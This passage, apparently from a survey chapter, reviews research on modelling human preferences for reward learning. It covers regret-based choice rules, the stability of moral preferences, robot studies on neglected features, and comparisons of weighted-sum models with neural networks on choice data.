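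Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people look at *regret* instead, meaning how much worse the behaviour was than the best available. When actions have certain outcomes,

regret = V(start) − [summed reward + V(end)],

where V(s) is the highest total anyone could still collect from state s onwards. People then prefer the clip with the lower regret, with the usual logit noise.

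Suppose two clips each show three minutes of a bus ride by a passenger who starts ten minutes from their stop. In the first clip the bus heads towards the stop, and in the second it heads away. Both clips have a summed reward of −0.3, so the usual rule predicts an even split in preferences. After the first clip, seven minutes remain and the regret is −1.0 − (−0.3 − 0.7) = 0. After the second, the passenger needs 13 minutes to reach the stop, so the regret is −1.0 − (−0.3 − 1.3) = 0.6. The regret rule predicts that 65% of answers will favour the first clip.

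To test the two rules, Knox and colleagues built a game in which a van crosses a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50. Each move used $1 or $2 of fuel, each coin added $1, and each roadblock subtracted $1. The researchers taught participants these amounts and let them drive the van, then showed each participant 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips. The researchers excluded 58 of the 143 participants for poor scores on a comprehension test and 35 for preferring to hit a sheep. The other 50 gave 1,812 usable answers.

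Because the researchers knew the reward, they could calculate all three parts of the formula for every clip. They also fitted a more general rule with a separate weight on each part.

| Rule | Weight on start value | Weight on summed reward | Weight on end value | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Summed reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.620 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.573 |
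| Fitted weights | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.548 |

The table scales the weights so that the largest is 1. People gave where a clip ended nearly as much weight as what the van collected on the way, and gave its starting position about half the weight that the regret rule requires. The log-losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 54% for people's actual answers under summed reward, 56% under regret and 58% under the fitted rule. Regret is clearly better than summed reward here, but all three rules leave much unexplained.

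The experiment tests the choice rule but not the weighted sum. Participants judged a reward that the researchers had taught them, so their answers provide no evidence about whether people's own preferences are weighted sums. Because the researchers kept barely a third of the participants, the result applies to people who understood the game well.

#### Why the rule matters for the weights

A wrong choice rule can ruin the inferred reward. If both clips have the same number of steps, adding a constant to every step's reward changes both sums equally and leaves the predicted answers the same. But adding 0.20 to every minute of a bus ride turns a penalty of 0.10 into a bonus of 0.10, and a machine with that reward would stay on the bus forever.

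When Knox and colleagues used summed reward to learn from their first batch of answers, the resulting behaviour was always worse than moving at random. They then collected extra pairs in which one clip reached its end earlier than the other, to give the summed-reward rule a better chance. Both rules led to near-perfect driving with several hundred answers or more from the combined data, but the regret rule did so more often with samples of roughly 20 to 90 answers.

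They also proved that unlimited answers based on regret always reveal the best behaviour, even if people never make a mistake, but that error-free answers based on summed reward may not. Suppose a gamble pays either +11 or −10 with equal chance, and the alternative pays nothing. Someone ranking the outcomes will put the win first, nothing second and the loss last. The ranking would be the same if the win were only +9, even though the gamble is worth taking at +11 but not at +9.

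Regret is harder to compute, because V depends on the best plan for the weights the program is trying. Knox and colleagues calculated the average feature totals of 70 policies in advance and, for each set of weights, used the policy that scored highest. A large task might need a much better collection of policies.

The rule also assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour. *SP3O* (2026) criticises this assumption and proposes a rule between the two, which partly accounts for the future but requires less knowledge of how the world works. Marklund and Van Roy's rule, which *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* adopts, adds the value of the end state to the summed reward and ignores the value of the start state. If both clips begin in the same state, the start values cancel, so the rule matches regret as long as the person judges the end state by the best available plan.

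A designer who wants to keep summed reward can show people whole trajectories. Regret and summed reward give identical predictions when two trips start in the same place, run to completion and involve no luck, as in the choice between a bus and a taxi. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares full trajectories for this reason, even though this makes it harder to tell which part of a trip the person liked.

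A missing feature can look like a wrong choice rule. In a study in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared robot clips, each shown with its summed reward above it. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the clip with the lower sum because the movement in the other looked clumsy or indirect. Disliking indirect movement might reflect regret, but the complaint about clumsiness suggests that they cared about something the reward didn't include.

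#### Teaching people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people answer instead of changing the model. They used the delivery game again and compared people they had steered towards one rule with a control group. "Yes" in the table means a statistically significant shift.

| What the researchers did | People in each group | Shift towards summed reward | Shift towards regret |
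|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the sum or the regret of each clip | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game, then asked about another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Yes, but small | No |

The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking instead which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people's answers towards summed reward. The question of which path reflected "better decision-making" had no clear effect, perhaps because most people already read the control question that way. Even after people were trained in summed reward, their answers about the second game fitted it less well than the control group's answers fitted regret.

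In a version with tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, the question about "better decision-making" again produced no significant shift towards regret. A new question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", didn't move people significantly towards the rule the researchers were aiming for, but it did move them towards regret.

Researchers can display the exact regret only if they already know the reward, so training and wording are the practical options. The groups used to test these were tiny, and the significance tests treated each answer as a separate observation although one person gave up to 50, so the p-values overstate the strength of the evidence. People trained in summed reward followed it closely, but a program that learned from their answers did worse than one that learned from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity about constants,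 which remains however closely people follow the rule.

### Asking the same person again

All these experiments assume that a person keeps one set of weights for at least a session. An analyst who uses the weights later also assumes that they haven't changed since. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeating the questions in ten sessions over two weeks. People changed their answers to controversial cases about 10% to 18% of the time.

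A person's answers can change between sessions even if their weights don't. Suppose someone gives each year on the waiting list a weight of 0.5 and each year of age a weight of −0.1. A 30-year-old who has waited two years and a 50-year-old who has waited six both score −2.0, so under the logit rule the person chooses between them at random each time. If the older patient has instead waited ten years, they lead by 2 points. The person then chooses them 88% of the time and departs from that usual answer in about 12% of sessions.

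Boerstler and colleagues also found that people were less consistent and took longer to answer on cases they found difficult. The drift-diffusion model predicts this pattern when two totals are close, so the finding favours fixed weights. But a person who worked out their view from scratch each time might also be slow and inconsistent on hard cases.

The direction of the changes would be more informative. If the weight on waiting rose from 0.5 to 0.6 during the fortnight, the older patient in the first example would gain a lead of 0.4, and the person would choose them 60% of the time instead of 50%. Across many pairs, the later answers would shift towards whoever had waited longer, whereas random errors would produce no consistent shift. An analyst could look for this shift by fitting the early and late sessions separately, although detecting one this small would take many answers.

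Even when someone's weights have really shifted, it can be unclear which weights to use. *Moral Change or Noise?*, which also concerns kidney allocation, distinguishes legitimate changes in a person's moral reasoning from changes due to inattention, bias or other arbitrary causes. A machine should follow the first kind and ignore the second. If someone starts to give more weight to waiting time because they have read about life on dialysis, averaging their old and new weights would misrepresent what they now think. Averaging is right for a tired person who clicked carelessly, but the answers alone may look the same in both cases.

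*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) raises the more basic doubt that people may not have stable moral preferences or a well-defined moral utility function. If they don't, there would be no true weights to estimate from their repeated answers, and a model fitted to those answers would only summarise what people said on the days they were asked.

Some instability could come from a feature that nobody recorded. Chen, Williams and colleagues modelled preferences that depend on who received scarce resources in the past, and illustrated the model with small experiments about a hypothetical epidemic. A person might give one kidney to a younger patient and the next to someone who has waited longer, because they want both groups to get a fair share over time. An analyst who saw only the patients' ages and waiting times would conclude that the person had changed their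 mind. Adding past allocations to the state would let fixed weights describe both decisions.

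## User studies with robots

Robot researchers usually test the whole weighted-sum procedure, in which a person teaches a robot, a program fits the weights, and the robot acts on them. They seldom test the model's assumptions one at a time. Success can mean that the weights predict the person's answers to new questions, that the person likes what the robot does, or that the teaching takes little time and effort.

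A robot with badly wrong weights can still please its owner if the errors don't change which trajectory scores highest. A robot may also behave badly even when its weights predict nearly all of the owner's answers, because it searches for the highest-scoring trajectory it can find, which may be unlike any the owner was asked about.

In most of these studies, the researchers also tell participants which preferences to follow. For example, they might tell a participant to keep a cup upright and away from a laptop, then score the result against weights they chose themselves. This lets them measure errors exactly but, as in the delivery game, doesn't test people's own preferences. When participants follow their own preferences, the true weights are unknown, so researchers have to ask participants whether they like the result, or check how well the fitted weights predict answers left out of the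 fitting.

### From demonstrations to questions

Palan and colleagues had 15 people teach a Fetch robot to move its hand to a target while keeping the hand low and avoiding a block. The researchers set these goals. Each person taught the robot once with five demonstrations, steering the arm from a keyboard, and once with a single demonstration followed by 15 comparison queries. The participants then watched the real arm act on each set of fitted weights, in a layout different from the one used in teaching.

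Participants thought the robot they had taught with questions did the task better, and they would rather use that method again (p = 0.02 for both). Palan and colleagues chose the numbers of demonstrations and questions so that both methods would work about equally well for a simulated user. The gap therefore probably reflects how hard it is for real people to steer an arm from a keyboard, which several participants complained about. Some robots taught only with demonstrations put so much weight on avoiding the block that they didn't reach for the target when the block stood closer to them.

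Participants didn't rate the combined method as easier (p = 0.30). The program took about 45 seconds to produce each question. One participant found it hard to work out what the questions were about and wanted the robot to point out, for instance, which motion avoided collisions better.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) reprinted that experiment alongside others in which people followed their own preferences. Participants first ranked a list of features to help them stay consistent. They then answered 30 questions in random order, half chosen by volume removal and half by information gain, without knowing which was which. Fifteen people did this for a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 did it for the real Fetch arm. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all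 three tasks. After the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the trajectory that scored highest under the weights learned from those questions.

That is good evidence that one way of choosing questions works better than another. But both trajectories in the final comparison came from weighted sums of the same features, so the result can't show how well any weighted sum describes the participants' preferences. Ranking the features beforehand may also have encouraged participants to judge the motions by the features the researchers had chosen.

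### Questions about neglected features

A robot that starts from demonstrations inherits their gaps. Someone guiding an arm that holds a cup of coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and forget how close it passes to a laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model this by giving each feature its own attention level β:

chance of a trajectory ∝ exp(β₁w₁f₁ + β₂w₂f₂ + …),

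where each f is a feature total. Only the product of β and w affects what people do. A person who cares about the laptop but forgot it (β = 0) behaves just like one who doesn't care about it (w = 0).

Their method looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, because people usually keep a feature within a narrow range when they are controlling it. To decide how much variation counts as a lot, it uses simulated trajectories, some of which take the feature into account and some of which don't. A language model screens out features that a typical person would consider irrelevant to the task. The person may have neglected the features that remain or may not care about them, so the robot names them and asks for more demonstrations.

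Merker and colleagues compared three ways for a robot to ask for demonstrations, using 12 people who guided a real arm by hand. They scored the learned reward on a scale where the best and worst test trajectories are 1 apart. When the robot named the neglected feature, three new demonstrations raised the score by 0.021. The score fell by 0.018 when the robot asked for demonstrations without guidance, and by 0.016 when it first showed its current behaviour. The differences are statistically clear but are only about 4% of the range. Part of the gain may also come from the fitting formula, which assumed that people concentrated on one feature when the robot had named it, but not in the other two conditions.

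Asking for more demonstrations burdens someone who has already struggled to give them, so a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), had the robot ask comparison queries instead. In the main scene, a simulated arm carries a cup of coffee over a cluttered table. Four features matter: the horizontal distances from a laptop and from a person, the height above the table, and how upright the cup is. The distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker are distractors. In a second scene, the arm carries a pointed utensil near a stove, a person and an overhead rack.

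The robot begins with a belief about the weights, which it fits to ten demonstrations and summarises as a bell curve. An ordinary method would start asking questions from there. Merker and colleagues edit the belief first:

- For features that the demonstrator handled consistently, they keep the estimated weights.
- For neglected features, they discard the estimates and treat all weights as equally likely, within a limit on the overall length of the weight vector.
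- For distractors, they pull the weights towards zero, more strongly when a language model consistently calls the feature irrelevant.

The second edit matters because a neglected feature can produce an estimate that is precise but wrong. Suppose the true weight on distance from the person is 0.5, but the demonstrations give an estimate of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05. If the first few answers give an estimate of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.2, a robot that combines the two estimates gets about 0.08, while one that has discarded the estimate from the demonstrations gets 0.5.

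After the edits, most of the uncertainty is about the neglected features, so the pairs of motions with the highest information gain tend to differ in those features. The robot can also add an explanation, naming the feature and asking the person to focus on it. The program then fits the weights as if no other feature had influenced the answers.

In simulation, the researchers tested every combination of one or two neglected features, for a total of 20 cases across the two scenes. They scored each method by the true reward of the 20 test trajectories that its weights ranked highest. The edited belief outperformed the ordinary one by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance from the person and whether the utensil pointed at them. Correcting only the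 distractors helped less, so much of the gain came from discarding misleading weights. When the method wrongly flagged a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, it discarded useful information and initially performed worse.

#### The experiment with 12 people

Twelve people then answered questions about the coffee scene under all four combinations of belief (ordinary or edited) and explanations (with or without). The researchers told them to keep the cup upright, close to the table, and away from both the laptop and the person, and showed them three good trajectories. Participants watched pairs of simulated motions on a screen and chose one from each pair, ten times with the laptop as the neglected feature and ten times with the person.

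A simulated demonstrator, not the participants, supplied the same faulty demonstrations for everyone, and the researchers told the program which feature the demonstrator had neglected. The experiment therefore tested the edited belief and the explanations, but not the robot's ability to detect a neglected feature.

Both changes improved the learned reward after ten questions (p < 0.001 for each), and each helped more in combination with the other (p = 0.002). Used alone, they helped about equally. The gain from using both was 5.84 times its standard deviation across participants, compared with 1.36 for the edited belief alone and 1.55 for the explanations alone. These ratios, which are very large for a behavioural experiment, measure how consistent a gain is across participants rather than its size. Participants could be expected to show similar gains because they shared the same goals, answer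 key and faulty starting point.

| Starting belief | Explanation | Workload (0–100) | Average rank (1 = favourite) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Edited | No | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Edited | Yes | 17.2 | 2.08 |

The explanations reduced workload and made the questions easier to answer, which addresses the complaint from a participant in Palan and colleagues' study. Editing the belief did neither, which is unsurprising because people can't see that change. The differences in rank could be due to chance (p = 0.23).

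Merker and colleagues also compared these workloads with those of people in the earlier study who gave demonstrations after an explanation. Physical demand was far lower for people who answered questions (3.8 against 31.7). Their overall workload was also lower (17.4 against 24.2), but with 12 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

### What a focused answer leaves out

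A commuter who attends only to the wait will always choose the shorter one. Their answers show that they dislike waiting, but not how many minutes of riding they would accept to avoid a minute of waiting. Merker and colleagues found the same drawback with explanations. In simulations with one neglected feature, robots that used explanations did best after a few questions and then got worse.

The limit on the length of the weight vector explains the decline. Suppose all four true weights are 0.5, and the demonstrations neglected only the distance from the person. The robot starts with a weight of about 0.58 on each of the other three features and zero on distance. If the human then always chooses the motion that stays further from the person, a distance weight of 0.9 fits those answers at least as well as 0.5. But that leaves only about 0.25 for each of the others, so the robot would tilt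 the cup far too much to gain a little distance.

The decline didn't appear with two neglected features, perhaps because answers that depend on both still show the trade-off between them. Some participants noticed the problem. One wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance the features without help.

In the simulations, adding explanations to the ordinary belief eventually made the results worse, but real participants did better with them after ten questions. Ten questions may be too few for the harm to show. People may also have kept weighing the other features despite the instruction, or they may have overlooked the neglected feature without it, which a simulated respondent never does. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot becomes more certain, but they haven't tested when to do so or whether changing the instructions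 would confuse people.

### Asking about single features as well

Another way to keep the trade-offs is to ask about both the whole options and their individual features. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, asked people which of two mushrooms they preferred, then which had the better colour, shape, smell and so on, and finally which features had mattered to the choice. They treated any feature a person didn't mention as irrelevant to that choice, and made extra training examples by swapping the values of those features between the two mushrooms while keeping the person's answer the same.

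This gets more out of each answer, but people don't always mention every feature they care about. Suppose the traveller from the running example picks the taxi and mentions only the shorter wait. The program might swap the riding times, so that the taxi takes 20 minutes and the bus 12, and record that the traveller still prefers the taxi. Under the traveller's actual weights, the chance of choosing the taxi after the swap is 13%.

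Peng and colleagues tested the method on 36 people recruited online, with no robot involved. The researchers gave them reward functions over six mushroom features and taught them to calculate how tasty each mushroom was. Answers about features and descriptions of what mattered produced accurate weights from fewer examples than choices between mushrooms alone, especially when only one or a few features counted. Participants knew exactly which features were relevant because they were applying a given formula, but people judging by their own tastes may not know this.

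The results on effort are harder to believe. People who also judged single features found the task harder and took longer than people who only chose between mushrooms. Yet those who judged single features and also wrote descriptions showed no significant increase in difficulty or time, even though they had more to do. Each group had only 12 people, so individual differences could explain the result.

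### When a push fits none of the features

All of these methods require the relevant feature to be on the robot's list. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, asked how a robot could notice when a feature is missing. In their studies, a person corrects a moving robot arm by pushing it. If the person wants the arm further from their body and the robot has no such feature, an ordinary method attributes the push to whichever listed feature happened to change, such as height above the table.

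Their method assumes that people don't waste effort. It finds the smallest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push:

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Here u is the actual push, u* is the smallest equivalent one, and k is the number of directions in which a push can act. Suppose k is 2 and the only listed feature is height. Someone pushes the arm 3 units sideways and 1 unit down, when 1 unit straight down would have lowered it just as much. The squared efforts are 10 and 1, so β̂ is about 0.11 and the person probably wasn't trying to change the height. If they had pushed only 0.2 units sideways and still 1 unit down, β̂ would be 25.

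The robot then updates its weights by

new w = old w + α × p × (feature totals after the push − totals before),

where α sets the size of the step and p is the estimated probability that the push concerned a listed feature. An ordinary method always uses p = 1. Bobu and colleagues worked out how p depends on β̂ from the pushes of 12 people whom they had told which feature to correct.

Another 12 people saw the motion they should teach a robot arm, then corrected the arm as it carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the relevant feature was missing from the robot's list, the cautious robot ended up closer to the desired motion than the ordinary one (p = 0.001), and people reported fewer unwanted changes. Caution did no harm when the feature was on the list. Participants didn't think the cautious robot understood the task any better, and it didn't, because a robot that ignores a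 correction it can't explain doesn't learn what the person meant.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extended the idea to demonstrations. The robot checks whether any of many sets of weights would make a demonstration look sensible. Twelve people guided the arm away from a laptop, which was on the robot's list of features, and ten of their demonstrations fitted the right weights well. No set of weights fitted when they kept the arm away from their own bodies, a feature the list left out.

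But when the person started in a different position, some paths that avoided the body also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently drew the wrong conclusion. Distance from the laptop was a proxy for the missing feature, as waiting was for the cold at the bus stop. A poor fit is also ambiguous, because this method can't tell whether a feature is missing, the person is clumsy, or people don't choose by the logit rule.

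A robot that detects a poor fit should therefore change its weights very little and gather more information. Bobu and colleagues suggest collecting more varied input, which makes it less likely that one wrong explanation will fit everything, and showing people what the robot has learned so that they can object. They also propose switching to a more flexible model when no weights fit. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) use a neural network from the start instead of a fixed list of features, arguing that robots will inevitably meet tasks whose features nobody has programmed.

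### How much a dozen people can establish

The small samples in these studies weaken the negative results much more than the positive ones. When the same 12 people try both methods, each person's results can be compared directly, so an effect that nearly everyone shows will stand out. But a paired comparison of 12 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, or about 1.2 with two separate groups of 12. The lack of a significant difference in overall workload between questions and demonstrations is therefore no evidence that the two are equally tiring. Many participants were also young, and ten of the 12 who corrected Bobu and colleagues' robot had technical backgrounds.

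The number of features also limits the conclusions. With four relevant features, a program can check all 16 possible sets of neglected ones, but with 20 features there are more than a million sets. People would also find it harder to keep 20 features in mind, so neglect should be more common in the tasks where it is harder to detect.

The biggest reservation is that the researchers chose the features. In the coffee experiment, they also stated the goals in terms of those features and scored the result with a weighted sum of them, so the experiment could not have shown that a weighted sum is the wrong kind of model.

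Even a feature with the right name may not measure what people mean by it. In Merker and colleagues' kitchen demonstration, the stove feature was the distance to the centre of the cooktop, so a knife could pass close to its edge and still score well. Bobu and colleagues added up the arm's height over the trajectory, so the best trajectory dropped to the table at once. Most people lowered the arm gradually, and the robot treated that as noise.

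*FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence of what people do without a list. The researchers interviewed 12 people who had compared 36 pairs of videos of an arm moving cans into bins. Everyone put either safety or efficiency first, and some had no interest in specialist measures of robot performance. Most considered their criteria in order of importance. If that means no gain in speed could make up for a collision, no finite weights would describe their preferences. But people may also name safety first because its weight is large.

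Their criteria also shifted as they watched. One person at first penalised the arm for knocking a can over, but cared less after seeing that it could still pick the can up. The interviews suggested that people also overlook details and tire. In a second study, 42 people compared 105 pairs each. Those whose screens highlighted unusual feature values and the relevant video frames labelled more consistently but took longer. Some of the noise that a logit rule attributes to people's choices may therefore come from how researchers present the options.

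A direct test of the weighted sum would let users follow their own goals, set aside some of their answers for testing, and ask some questions twice. The repeated questions would show how accurate any model could be. If a person has a 90% chance of giving their usual answer each time, their two answers to a repeated question will agree 82% of the time, and no model can be expected to predict more than 90% of their answers. A weighted sum that predicted 88% would be close to that limit, while one that predicted 70% would be missing something about what the person wants.

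## Predictive comparisons with more flexible models

Robotics researchers rarely test a weighted sum on user answers left out of the fitting, but economists, psychologists and transport researchers have done so with much larger datasets. They fit a weighted sum and a more flexible model to the same choices, then compare how well each predicts the choices left out. The flexible models allow curved effects, such as a penalty that grows faster as a wait gets longer, and interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another.

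### The best possible score

A model with enough parameters can reproduce any record of past choices by memorising it. Researchers therefore score models on *held-out* data, which they didn't use for fitting. In five-fold *cross-validation*, they divide the data into five parts, fit the model to four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. Memorising chance patterns in the fitted data doesn't help a model predict new choices, so held-out scores allow a fair comparison between a model with four weights and one with millions.

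Even a perfect model can't fully predict inconsistent choices. For the traveller in the running example, it does best by predicting the bus every day, which is right 57% of the time. Accuracy on data pooled across people has a similar limit. If 70% of the people facing a choice take the bus, and no recorded feature distinguishes them from the other 30%, no model can be right more than 70% of the time.

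Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, proposed judging a model by how much of the achievable improvement it delivers:

completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error).

For the traveller, a coin toss is wrong 50% of the time and a perfect model would be wrong 43% of the time. A model that is wrong 45% of the time makes 5 of the 7 possible percentage points of improvement, so it is 71% complete. To estimate the lowest achievable error, Fudenberg and colleagues use a lookup table that stores the average answer to each question. This works only if many people have answered the same questions.

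They applied the measure to 8,906 answers from 179 students in Zurich. Each answer gave the certain amount of money that a student valued as much as one of 50 lotteries.

| Prediction rule | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff of the lottery | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

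Expected utility is a weighted sum. Its features are the probabilities of the possible payoffs, and each weight is how much that payoff is worth to the person. Cumulative prospect theory also transforms the probabilities. With the fitted parameters, a 5% chance of the first prize counts as almost 10%, and a 50% chance as 33%. The fitted value of money is almost linear in the amount, so nearly all the improvement comes from transforming the probabilities. A model that used the transformed probabilities as features could still be a weighted sum, so the error in this case was in the choice of features.

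The lookup table's error looks large because it reflects differences between students and variation within each student's answers. No formula that uses only the payoffs and probabilities can remove it. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest grouping people by their other answers or their response times.

*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that several papers have found economic models nearly complete on their data. But Fudenberg and colleagues found that a leading model of how people play an unfamiliar game was about 68% complete on one set of games and 97% complete on another, where one move was clearly better. Their best model of how people make up "random" coin flips was only 24% complete.

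A model can also score well because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes a companion measure, restrictiveness, which is low when a model can also fit a wide range of invented patterns. Accurate predictions from a short weighted sum are therefore more informative than equally accurate ones from a large neural network.

### Why rough weights predict well

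The classic case for simple sums is psychologist Robyn Dawes's 1979 paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, which compared how well experts and formulas predicted outcomes, such as a student's grades, rather than choices. Some formulas had weights fitted to data. Others gave every feature the same weight, or used weights with sensible signs but random sizes. The table gives the correlation between each prediction and the actual outcome.

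| Outcome predicted | Experts or judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (861 patients, 11 test scores) | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades at Illinois (90 students, 10 measures) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon (111 students, 3 measures) | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of an ellipse under a hidden formula (3 features) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

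Equal weights beat the judges in every row, and random weights at least matched them. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which features to look at, and know whether each one is positively or negatively related to the outcome, but are bad at combining them.

The exact weights matter little here because different weighted sums of the same features tend to give similar results. If X and Y are unrelated and on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, and it is higher if X and Y tend to rise together. Fitted weights also reflect chance patterns in the sample. By Dawes's rule of thumb, they need 15 to 20 observations per feature to predict new cases better than equal weights do. The diagnosis study, where fitted weights clearly predicted better, had 78 patients per test score, while the study of grades had nine students per measure.

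Daniel Kahneman later endorsed the argument in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. In a passage that Cook quotes, he wrote that more recent research had often found equal weights to be better than fitted ones.

The argument requires that each feature affect the outcome in the same direction whatever the values of the others. Dawes called such features conditionally monotone. The hidden formula for the ellipses was ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k were scores for size, eccentricity and greyness. This formula consists entirely of interactions, but it satisfies the condition because raising any score always raises the value, so a plain sum approximates it closely.

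Dawes also noted that the agreement between sums holds as long as the features aren't negatively correlated. In many choices they are negatively correlated, because options that are both slower and more expensive disappear from the market, and among those that remain, the faster ones tend to cost more. If X and Y have a correlation of −0.5, the correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y falls to 0.50, and at −0.8 it is zero. In the running example, halving the weight on money turns the bus's lead of 0.3 into a lead of 0.7 for the taxi.

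In one of Dawes's own examples, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman helped the Denver police choose a bullet by giving equal weight to stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. All but eight of the bullets were inferior to some other bullet. Any sensible weights would have led to one of those eight, but the choice among them depended on the weights. Rough weights are therefore good for screening out poor options but much less reliable for choosing among good ones.

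### Routes through Singapore

Scarce data is no longer a reason to prefer a simple sum when millions of choices have been recorded. In *DeepLogit*, Oon, Mepparambath and Feng (2025) used smart-card records of about 4.5 million public transport journeys made in Singapore on one weekday. For each journey, they generated the alternative routes and tried to predict which one the passenger would take. Their basic model was a weighted sum of the logarithms of riding time, fare, walking time and number of transfers, with the logit choice rule.

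They then added squares and products of the features, and finally tried a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. The larger models could also use the passenger's type of fare card and the land use around each station, for a total of 97 features. The last column is calculated from each model's average log-loss.

| Model | Parameters | Held-out accuracy | Typical probability given to the chosen route |
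|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 4 features | 4 | 75.2% | 46% |
| Weighted sum, 97 features | 97 | 75.3% | 46% |
| With squares and products, 4 features | 14 | 77.5% | 48% |
| With squares and products, 97 features | 4,850 | 78.7% | 51% |
| The same, four main weights fixed | 4,478 | 77.8% | 49% |
| Transformer, four main weights fixed | 3.4 million | 82.9% | 59% |
| Transformer, nothing fixed | 3.4 million | 83.6% | 61% |

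The extra 93 features barely changed the weighted sum's accuracy. This is expected for the fare card, which is the same on every route and so cancels out unless it interacts with a route feature, for example if students care more about fares than adults do. A standard correction for overlapping routes, which addresses the red bus/blue bus problem, also left accuracy at 75.2%.

In the models with fixed weights, Oon and colleagues first fitted the plain weighted sum, then held its weights on time, fare, walking and transfers constant while the network learned the rest. In the transformer version, the four features bypass the network and join its output only at the end. A planner can therefore still read off how passengers trade riding against walking. Fixing the weights lowered the transformer's accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, but the transformer still made nearly a third fewer errors than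 the plain sum.

The size of the transformer's lead is less certain than the table suggests. Random splitting can put journeys between the same two stations in both the fitting and the test data. The transformer might then identify stations from the land around them and memorise which route is popular there, which wouldn't help it predict choices on a new line. The plain sum was also at a slight disadvantage, because the researchers fixed its weight on fares at −1 even though the logit rule had already set the scale. They also didn't estimate the best achievable accuracy, so we don't know how close either model comes to it.

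### Gambles and games

Psychologists have run similar comparisons on choices between gambles, where they can ask thousands of different questions. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset. They used neural networks to search for the best version of each theory. Accuracy here means how often the model predicted the gamble that most people chose.

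| Theory | What it allows | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Any worth for each payoff | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | Bent probabilities as well | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | Different curves for different pairs of gambles | 84.2% |
| Unconstrained network | Anything | 84.8% |

Expected utility, the weighted sum, therefore falls 3.4 percentage points short of a network with no constraints. Weighting the probabilities nonlinearly closes less than a third of that gap, although it closed nearly all of the gap for the Zurich lotteries. Peterson and colleagues found much less overweighting of small probabilities than researchers usually report, partly because they asked about a wider range of gambles. The gap between a weighted sum and a more flexible model thus depends heavily on which gambles people are asked about.

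The largest gain came from letting the contents of one gamble affect the value of the other, a context effect that no sum with a fixed total for each option can reproduce. But some of the gain may come from the choice rule. The simpler theories made some of their worst predictions on pairs where every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other. Nearly everyone picks the better gamble, but the logit rule predicts many mistakes when the gap in value is small, as it did for the blue bus that was 10 cents cheaper. The mixture model skips the calculation for such pairs and uses a fixed probability.

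These results depend on large datasets. On datasets the size of earlier ones, theories written by people tended to beat the machine-learning models. An open competition to predict choices between gambles had a similar result. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019) gave entrants people's choices on 210 problems and asked them to predict choices on 60 new ones. They scored each entry by how many people one would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model did.

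The winning entry scored 23.7. It combined many small decision trees, and its features included the predictions of a psychological model called BEAST, which assumes that people respond to average payoffs and to the chance of regret. The best entry without machine learning scored 22.7, which was not statistically distinguishable from the winner's score. The only entry that used no psychological theory scored 15.2 and came 16th out of 20.

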